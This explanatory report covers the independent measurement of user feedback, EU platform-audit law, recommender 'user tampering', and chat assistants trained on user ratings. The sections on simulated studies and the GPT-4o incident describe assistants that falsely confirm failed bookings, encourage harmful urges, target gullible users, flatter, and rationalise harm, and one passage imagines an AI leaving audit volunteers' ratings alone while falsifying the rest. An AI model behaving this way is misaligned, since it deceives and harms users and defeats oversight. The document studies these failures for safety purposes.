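A researcher can collect data from users instead of relying on the company's extract. With the users' permission, a browser extension can record which posts or answers they see and which buttons they press, and the researcher can ask them how satisfied they were. The researcher then holds the raw record and decides the wording and timing of the questions.

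Asking people to install a research browser extension is an expensive way to estimate satisfaction. Even if 1,000 participants were a random sample of users, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, too wide to detect a one-point difference between two versions. In practice, people who install the extension differ from those who don't, and a desktop extension misses use of the phone app.

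A small group of volunteers can check whether a company's feedback records are genuine. Suppose they press thumbs-down 100 times and then ask the company for copies of their own data, as EU data protection law entitles them to do. If something has removed or reversed 5% of all bad ratings at random, the probability that all 100 are intact is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The volunteers needn't be typical users, but the test can fail if the company or its AI system recognises them, because it could then leave their ratings alone and falsify the rest.

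Even a perfect match would not show that the company calculated its published metric from those records. Someone with access to the code has to check the calculation, so volunteers' data and an audit are useful for checking different things.

Researchers can also collect publicly viewable content by *scraping*, the automated copying of web pages. *Digital Services Act*, an article from the German outlet Netzpolitik, explains that this lets them gather platform data without the operator's help and compare it with what the operator supplies. Scraping can show which posts a platform displays publicly, but not how individual users rated them.

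### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits under Article 37 and to give outside researchers access to data under Article 40. The European Commission designates which services count as very large, and they must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Designated services must undergo an independent audit every year (PPC Land, 2026). The audit covers compliance with the Act, so an auditor would examine whether a company had properly assessed the risks of its recommender system, but would not necessarily verify the average viewing time the company reports to advertisers.

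Even the user count that triggers these duties comes from the company. According to PPC Land, the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method behind them. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated in August 2026, had declared 46.6 million users. A counting rule that left out 3.5% of them would have put it below the threshold. Because a company gains from a low engagement metric here, an independent check has to look for undercounting as well as overcounting.

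Under Article 40(12), researchers apply to the company for data already public on its site, such as posts, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Ireland's regulator oversees most of the designated services because they have their European base there. For non-public data, researchers apply through a national regulator under Article 40(4), and have been able to do so since 29 October 2025, as RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) reports. Clicks, return visits and thumbs ratings are normally non-public, so a study of user feedback would usually need the regulator's approval.

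Under that route, the regulator first assesses the researcher and the project, then sends the company a reasoned request. The company can ask for changes, and the dispute may go to mediation before anyone receives data. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, which the law firm Matheson wrote after the Irish regulator issued its guidance in February 2026, reports that the regulator had not yet used this power. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight Article 40 applications that the regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

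Enforcement has gone further on public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence. For the first five months of the rule, X had no defined process for assessing applications, and in May 2024 it accepted only 4.7% of them. Three employees handled the requests part-time. X's terms also prohibited researchers from scraping the site.

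In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to offer free access, speed up its screening and allow eligible researchers to scrape. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* that a group tracking applications had not recorded a single researcher who got direct access from X. He argues that the only way to test the plan is to submit new applications. Other cases remain open, including an investigation into whether Meta gives outsiders a tool for monitoring election debate in real time (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*).

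The Digital Services Act partly covers chat assistants. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the additional duties apply from January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat may qualify as one.

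The answer matters for user feedback because many conversations involve no web search. The Act lists harm to users' mental well-being among the risks that researchers may study, so a researcher studying whether flattery harms users would have a plausible reason to request ratings from ordinary chats. No regulator has ruled on such a request to OpenAI because the duty has not begun. An assistant can also fall under the Act as part of a designated platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X's recommender systems and Grok, the assistant built into X.

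The EU's AI Act places a separate monitoring duty on providers of *high-risk* AI systems, such as systems used to screen job applicants. Frik and colleagues summarise it as a duty to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. Providers can do all of this internally, so the duty does not require independent measurement. A general chat assistant is not high-risk simply because many people use it.

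### Privacy, secrecy, cost and payment

People tell chat assistants about their health, money and relationships, so giving outsiders access to conversation logs can harm users. Auditors often don't need the conversations, though. To verify a satisfaction rate, they need the ratings, the time of each rating and each user's probability of being asked for one. Bagchi and colleagues found the change in Facebook's feed using only view counts. Researchers who do need the text can read it on a secure machine at the company, but the company then controls their tools and can see what they are looking for.

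Companies sometimes apply the privacy argument too broadly. X rejected researchers from outside the EU on data protection grounds. The Commission replied that Article 40(12) does not restrict where researchers live, and that X had to make sure any data transfer abroad was lawful.

Companies have a reasonable concern about trade secrets in ranking algorithms, since competitors could copy a published formula and spammers could exploit it. Under the Digital Services Act, the regulator weighs a company's confidentiality concerns before deciding what the researcher receives. A company could also publish the dates of ranking changes and the metrics they affected without publishing the formula. Those details would have been enough to warn Guess and colleagues. An auditor can inspect the formula under a confidentiality agreement, though readers then have to trust the auditor's findings.

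Outside measurement can also cost researchers money. X steered rejected applicants towards the kind of paid access that cost $5,000 a month or more, and the Commission found that such charges unlawfully restricted research. For the developer, outside measurement mainly takes staff time and slows releases. The developer can limit both effects by having an outsider audit a random selection of releases, provided it doesn't know in advance which ones. If 10% of releases were audited and a company misreported the metric for 20 of its releases, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of those 20 was audited.

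The audited company usually pays the auditor. Article 37 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor and send the company the bill. It could also have a second firm repeat part of the work, which would give the first firm a reason to be careful. X's plan includes an external audit whose recommendations X must carry out in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. But the Board for Digital Services, which helps to coordinate oversight of the Act, judged the audit measures insufficient.

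## Why an accurate meter does not stop a system from changing its users

An auditor with full access to a platform's logs and code could confirm that every recorded click happened and that the program counted each one once. The recommender might still have raised its score by changing what people click on. An article can change a reader's opinions or interests, which affect what they click on later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender that manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement.

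### The path through the user

A *causal influence diagram* shows what a system's decisions can affect and which of those effects change its reward. It consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. *Decision nodes* are the system's choices, *utility nodes* are the quantities it tries to maximise, and the remaining nodes are facts about the world, such as a user's opinions. An arrow into a decision node means the system knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when it chooses. Any other arrow means the node at its start influences the node at its end.

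For a recommender that earns reward from clicks, there are three routes from a recommendation to the reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{click on that item} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{state of the meter} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{reward}$$

The developer wants the system to use the first route. The second is tampering with the logs, code or settings, and separation closes it by removing the recommendation's direct effect on the meter. Separation does not close the route through the user's opinions. In that case, the meter still works as the developer built it and correctly records the clicks of a user whose opinions have changed.

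The developer also can't easily remove the causal links from recommendations to users' opinions and from those opinions to clicks. People's opinions respond to what they read, and if users clicked regardless of their opinions and interests, the recommender would have nothing to personalise.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse a similar diagram of posts, opinions and clicks. They define an *instrumental control incentive*, which exists when a system's influence on some variable, considered apart from its other effects, makes a difference to its expected reward. Let $D$ be the decision, $X$ the variable and $U$ the total reward. The system has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

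$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{pa}^D]$$

Here $\text{pa}^D$ is what the system observes before deciding. $U_{X_d}$ is the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while the actual decision kept all its other effects.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the reward. The user's later opinions are on such a path, and so are the clicks, as the designer intends. The user's initial opinions affect clicks too, but they are not on such a path because the recommender cannot influence them.

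The proof shows that the incentive is possible, but not how strong it is, because that depends on numbers that aren't in the diagram. The definition also excludes side effects. A recommender that makes people angrier but gains no clicks from their anger has no incentive to control it, though the harm may be the same.

### Fifteen clicks instead of twelve

As an illustration, suppose a recommender shows a user 30 political articles and receives a reward of 1 for every click. The user clicks on an article from their own side with probability 0.4, so 30 such articles bring an expected 12 clicks.

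The recommender could instead start with ten articles from the opposing side. The user clicks on these with probability 0.1, but they harden the user's views, and the user then clicks on own-side articles with probability 0.7. The expected total is

$$10 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.7 = 15$$

These clicks are all real, and the meter counts them correctly. The developer's dashboard shows a 25% improvement, and an honest audit confirms it.

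To apply the definition of an instrumental control incentive, we can keep the second schedule of articles but hold the user's opinions as they would have been under the first. The total would then be $10 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.4 = 9$ clicks, so the change in opinions gains the recommender 6 clicks.

This gain appears only after 20 articles. After ten, the hardening schedule has brought 1 click and the ordinary one 4, and after 20 both have brought 8. A recommender trained solely to get the next click would never choose the hardening schedule, nor would one whose discount $\gamma$, the weight on later rewards, was below about 0.95 per article. An A/B test would favour the ordinary schedule if it stopped after ten articles and the hardening one if it ran for all 30. Developers often run longer tests to measure long-term user satisfaction, but in this case a longer test would select the version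 that manipulates users.

The developer also can't tell manipulation from education by the click count. A user who discovers an interest in astronomy through a recommended article might go from 0.4 to 0.7 on astronomy articles in the same way, and be glad of it. To call the hardening harmful, the developer has to judge which changes users would accept, and the logs don't record that.

### A simulated recommender that learned to polarise

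Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find a strategy like this. Their simulated recommender chose between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources 30 times per user and earned 1 for each click. It trained on five types of user, with these initial probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
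| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Showing a left-wing or right-wing user an item from the opposing side multiplied that user's probability of clicking on items from their own side by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Centrists did not change.

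The recommender did not have access to these probabilities, only to the number of items it had shown from each source and the number the user had clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain why a model of the problem still needs to include the user's hidden opinions. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their click histories are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics.

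Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning. They chose the basic version because it provably converges to the best policy, although large platforms would need the neural-network version. They then ran the learned policy for 10,000 episodes with each type of user.

The recommender exploited user tampering with every type of user except centrists. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of an episode recommending mainly left-wing and centrist items, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing items, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing items for the rest of the episode. For right-wing users, it did the reverse. The recommender had no way to change centrists, so they served as a control group, and it gave them recommendations in proportion to their initial preferences. The same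 three phases appeared with four other types of user that were not included in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy's rewards with those of two baselines. One chose sources at random. The other chose at random for the first ten recommendations, then always picked the source with the highest click rate so far. They describe the second baseline's total reward as similar to the learned policy's.

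Under the simulation's rules, a strong-left user would click about 7 times if recommendations were random and at most about 12 times under the second baseline. A recommender that knew the user's type from the start could get about 15 clicks with the best schedule. The learned policy had to discover the type first, so it lost part of that advantage.

Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying because retraining kept leading to the manipulative policy when a much less manipulative one would have received nearly the same reward. But the small difference in reward also means that a developer who ruled out the manipulation would probably lose few clicks, at least in this simulation.

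Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulation. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, and they acknowledge that their version is a great simplification. The effect is also strong. Each opposing item raises the click rate by 5.5% on average, and the increases compound and never fade, so 12 items would nearly double the rate. The simulation therefore provides no evidence that real users react this way, but it is good evidence that ordinary training will exploit such an effect where it exists, even if the algorithm never observes opinions and nobody tells it that they can change.

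### Why remedies for reward tampering do not transfer

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from tampering with the reward function. In their model, the user's hidden opinions affect the *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. The reward function gives 1 per click both before and after the opinions change. By changing the opinions, the recommender changes how its environment behaves and gets more reward from the same reward function.

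They conclude that remedies for reward tampering do not carry over. The reason is clear from three remedies that Everitt and colleagues describe in their work on reward tampering:

- In *current reward function optimisation*, the system judges every possible future by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. But 15 clicks beat 12 by today's function too.
- In *direct learning*, the system treats the reward function the user really intends as a fixed unknown, and feedback as evidence about it. A recommender that maximises clicks isn't trying to infer anything from them, since the clicks are the goal. To use this remedy, the developer would have to replace the goal with an estimate of what the user wants and specify what a manipulated user's clicks reveal about it. Everitt and colleagues say that this specification must come from the designer, because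 the system can't learn it from its own data.
- In *counterfactual reward*, the system uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a safe policy all along. Under any policy the function would still have been "1 per click", so this changes nothing.

Everitt and colleagues classify influence on users as feedback tampering because they are considering systems that learn their reward function from feedback. One of their examples is a social network that wears its users down until they like its content.

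The two classifications are compatible because they apply to different designs. If clicks are the reward, a change in the user alters only the environment's behaviour. If a developer trains a predictor on the clicks and uses its scores as the reward, as Meta did with hearts, a change in the user also alters the reward function. The remedies can be applied to this second design. In the illustrative case, a predictor that kept scoring articles by the user's original tastes would give the hardening schedule 9 points and the ordinary one 12. *Agent Incentives* proposes a reward of this kind, though it depends on a good model of what the user liked before any influence.

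### How selection can bring the incentive back

Since the benefit of the hardening schedule comes only later, a developer might train the recommender on immediate clicks alone. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this can fail to stop a system from changing its users. They define *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change that a learning algorithm causes in its own data. A recommender can cause one by changing people's interests or by changing who uses the service. Suppose its developer scores it on how accurately it predicts clicks, and it is right 90% of the time for half its users and 50% for the other half. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If the second half leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, although the recommender hasn't improved for anyone.

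An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *hidden* if the learner would not learn to act on it under the training method used, and *revealed* if it would. Training on immediate reward is meant to keep the incentive hidden.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with two very simple tasks. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the right guess for both is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. In the other task, the learner can take an extra half point at each step, but it then loses a full point at the next. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always take the half point. Forgoing it means giving up reward now for better conditions later, as with the ten opposing articles.

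Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and compares them at intervals. Each time, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often began to give up immediate reward to improve later conditions. Each one still trained on immediate reward, but by the time the outer loop compared them, some had gained more than they gave up, so the loop copied them.

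Choosing releases by A/B test is a similar outer loop. Suppose every version trains only on the next click, but one happens to show new users more opposing articles. After 30 articles, it has 15 clicks per user and the others have 12, so the developer releases it. The release decision therefore rewards the recommender for changing users' opinions, even though training did not.

Q-learning can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran it on the half-point task with the discount at zero and no selection among learners. In three of five runs, it gave up the half point 80–90% of the time. A policy usually repeats its last action, so when the learner gave up the half point, it had mostly done the same on the previous step, which made rewards higher. It credited the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

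Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If one learner improves later conditions, the next learner to arrive benefits, so selection no longer favours the one that made the improvement. In the two simple tasks, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training, though it still occurred up to 20% of the time with small populations and very short intervals. An A/B test could do the same by rotating users between versions, so that if one version hardened someone's views, another would get the extra clicks.

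But context swapping did not work well in the researchers' more realistic test, a simulated news recommender. Showing users an article in this simulation made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was low. Better recommenders may therefore be more prone to changing their users. As in the polarisation study, the researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the result shows what training does when users react this way, not how often they do.

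### What field experiments have found

The evidence from real feeds is mixed. Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes from turning off Facebook's algorithm, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*. However, Meta changed the algorithm during the experiment, which weakens the comparison. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two related experiments. Nyhan and colleagues showed users less from politically like-minded sources, and Guess and colleagues showed users fewer reshared posts. Neither change made attitudes less polarised.

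These results are evidence against a large, quickly reversible effect on political attitudes. They are weaker evidence against user tampering in general, because a recommender can gain clicks by changing someone's taste in videos or appetite for celebrity news without affecting their politics. Most participants had also presumably used the ranked feed for years. If it had already changed them, switching it off for a few months might not undo the change.

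Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) examined that possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X to its algorithmic or its chronological feed for seven weeks. The study had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Some had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. They ran the experiment independently of X, which avoided some of the problems of working from a company's data.

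Switching on the algorithm increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, and people who saw its feed began to follow conservative activists. Switching it off had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following these activists afterwards, which helps to explain the small effect.

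The follows are an example of feedback that is accurate but not independent of the system. Users chose to follow the accounts, and X could record those choices perfectly. But a developer who treats follows as evidence of what people want would partly be measuring what the algorithm had shown them.

The experiment found no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. The X result may also not apply to Facebook, since the platforms and years differed and the Meta experiments had no group that switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm.

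The X study is good evidence for one part of user tampering, that recommendations can change opinions. It is weaker evidence for another part, that changed opinions lead to later clicks, since engagement could have risen just because the posts were more gripping. The study also does not test whether X's algorithm promoted activist posts because of their effect on opinions. The algorithm may have promoted them just because they attracted more immediate engagement, in which case the shift in opinions was a side effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign users to two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they are trained to optimise, then compare the users' opinions and later clicks.

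Ranking can also change attitudes in ways many users might welcome. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms in a large field experiment with consenting participants. Four aimed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Three of the ten outcomes declared in advance showed statistically significant effects: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. If none of the ten had changed, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, three or more significant results would occur only about 1% of the time. The researchers conclude that the algorithms reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. If that holds on other platforms, a recommender could keep people's attention without making them more polarised, much as the second baseline did in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans.

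## Chat assistants trained and selected on user ratings

A recommender influences people mainly through the items it selects. A chat assistant writes the text its users read, so it can also flatter them, hide its mistakes or tell each of them what they hope to hear. It can often do this in a single reply, which the user may rate seconds later.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what can happen when a developer trains an assistant on user ratings. They used simulated users and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, old model, so the results are a poor guide to how often current assistants misbehave. But they do show, under controlled conditions, how such training can lead to misbehaviour.

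### Training on simulated thumbs

A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely. They repeated the process on new conversations with the updated assistant until the ratings stopped improving.

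The conversations covered four kinds of use:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, and wants support for it | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket or a reservation, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
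| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At the start, the assistant caused few problems outside the advice setting, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, the trained assistant encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling habit to take medication from work and sell it, calling this a loan. The researchers found the same pattern in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters.

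In the booking setting, the assistant learned to mislead even ordinary users. A typical user asks for three tickets to a Broadway show. The assistant calls the booking tool, which returns an error, but the user sees only the assistant's messages. The user tends to give a poor rating if the assistant admits the error, but is pleased if it says the tickets are booked, because nothing on the screen contradicts it. Training therefore made admissions rarer and false confirmations more common. The assistant also learned to ask for more details as if the failed call had never happened, or to question whether the trip was a good idea given the weather.

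### Why a separate meter would have recorded the same ratings

Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*, getting positive feedback by misleading or flattering users without serving them better. Everitt and colleagues had called much the same thing "feedback tampering", but Williams and colleagues reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as changes in their preferences or values. The booking setting is an example of gaming because the user's standards stay the same. The user wants a ticket throughout and approves only because the assistant has hidden the error.

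The researchers admit that either name would fit the mathematics. The advice setting is the hardest to classify because the assistant changes what users do, and users who follow its harmful advice then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. If their tastes changed permanently, this would be user tampering, as when a recommender hardens its readers' opinions.

None of the assistants altered a log or a program that computes a metric, so protecting the data, sampling at random and bringing in an outside auditor would not have changed the ratings. For example, the user who believed what the assistant said about the Broadway tickets would still have pressed thumbs-up.

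Independently checking whether a booking exists would catch the false confirmations, and so would asking for the rating after the date of the show. But neither would catch an assistant that talks users out of booking, since those users don't expect a ticket. To find these cases, the developer would have to compare the tool's error log with what the assistant told the user.

### One gameable user in fifty

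In their first experiments, Williams and colleagues assumed that every simulated user would reward harmful replies. This is plausible for booking, where nobody can see the tool, but not for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. They therefore divided the therapy users into *gameable* users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and users who did not. Each user had a short profile, like the memory that some assistants keep. Some profiles implied that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others implied that the user made independent decisions.

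When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. If encouragement raised those users' ratings from 4 to 9 out of 10, the overall average would rise by only 0.1. The assistant can still learn the pattern because it is trained on individual conversations, in which the user's profile and the high rating appear together. An independent sample of 500 users would include about ten gameable ones, who would report being satisfied.

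The assistant could target gameable users even when their profiles didn't make them sound gullible. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to target the gameable users even faster. When both groups sent identical opening messages, so that the only clues came later in the conversation, the assistant behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Removing sensitive details from user profiles would therefore not reliably prevent targeting.

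### Safeguards that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into the training data. This had little effect, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove those with harmful replies before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best, and some of the remaining manipulation was subtler. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter often missed. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the assistant learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

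Standard evaluations were no better at finding the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. Mixing safety data into the training improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place in therapy conversations. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger targeted behaviour.

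A judge model could recognise the more obvious cases when it read conversations like those used in training. To run that check, an outside evaluator would need such conversations from the developer's logs as well as the model.

The assistant's explanations of its own behaviour were also unreliable. When the researchers had one of the models write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had not trained it on written reasoning, so rewarding its replies had apparently distorted its explanations too.

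### How far to trust simulated users

Some of the setup is artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting a user who takes the harmful option always has a good experience. In three of the four settings, the model that rated the replies was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the assistant may have learned to write replies that a language model would rate highly but people would not.

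Williams and colleagues respond that the argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that targeting can emerge, but it doesn't establish how often it would. For example, real booking tools mostly work, so an assistant would have far fewer chances to learn that a false confirmation earns a better rating.

They cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), an experiment with people in which training on annotators' feedback had similar effects in lower-stakes tasks. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This is weaker evidence, since there are few such cases and few companies disclose how they train their models.

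### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

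OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

Training favours the honest reply when the weight $w$ is below one third and the flattering reply when it is above. A small increase in $w$ can therefore change which reply training favours, even though users' ratings of both stay the same.

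OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had doubts. It later called this the wrong decision. There was little other warning, because the standard evaluations generally looked good, none of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

The rollout started on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

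Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ratings were falsified, lost or miscounted. As with Meta's heart predictor, the same kind of signal was used to train the model and then as evidence for approving it. OpenAI concluded that the A/B test lacked the signals needed to reveal sycophancy. Its account doesn't specify which usage patterns the test measured or how they changed. Return visits would not have been a more reliable measure, since people who enjoy flattery may return for it.

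The testers' doubts were more useful than the ratings because they were a different kind of evidence. OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release. These changes make it easier to overrule the ratings with other evidence, but someone still has to be willing to do so when a model is popular.

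### How people rate replies that agree with them

The GPT-4o case shows that real users can approve of a sycophantic model, at least in a short test. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a preference for sycophancy in three datasets of human choices between chatbot replies. A language model scored how far each reply agreed with a claim the user had made and assessed whether the claim was valid. It matched human judgements of whether a reply agreed inappropriately about 92% of the time.

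| Collection | Who chose the better reply | Chosen reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this a weak preference, and find that much of it concerns claims that an assistant should agree with.

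But the result for Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where voters have mostly written the prompts themselves, is more worrying for user feedback. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and a slightly negative gap in Community Alignment. The overall gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

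These are raw comparisons, so agreeable replies may also have been better written. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) controlled for truthfulness and other qualities, and still found that people were more likely to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs.

Sycophantic approval from an assistant can harm users later. Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent on it. This dependence could bring users back more often, which would raise an engagement metric while making users worse off.

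To judge how many people are at risk, *Who's in Charge?* used an automated, privacy-preserving analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

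One in 300 is about a sixth of the 2% of users who were gameable in the therapy experiment. The two figures measure different things, since a vulnerable person may still rate a harmful reply poorly, but they make it plausible that a small minority of users is affected. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude traffic and carried minimal risk. A satisfaction rate for all conversations would therefore mostly reflect safe ones, so a developer would need separate figures for personal topics.

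A positive rating for a supportive reply need not be a mistake. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some people found the flattery irritating and tested for it by presenting deliberately weak ideas or comparing answers from other assistants. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and found it helpful. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, according to a rough count based on word lists. A thumbs-up could therefore come from a user the reply comforted or from one it made more dependent.

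### Where sycophancy comes from

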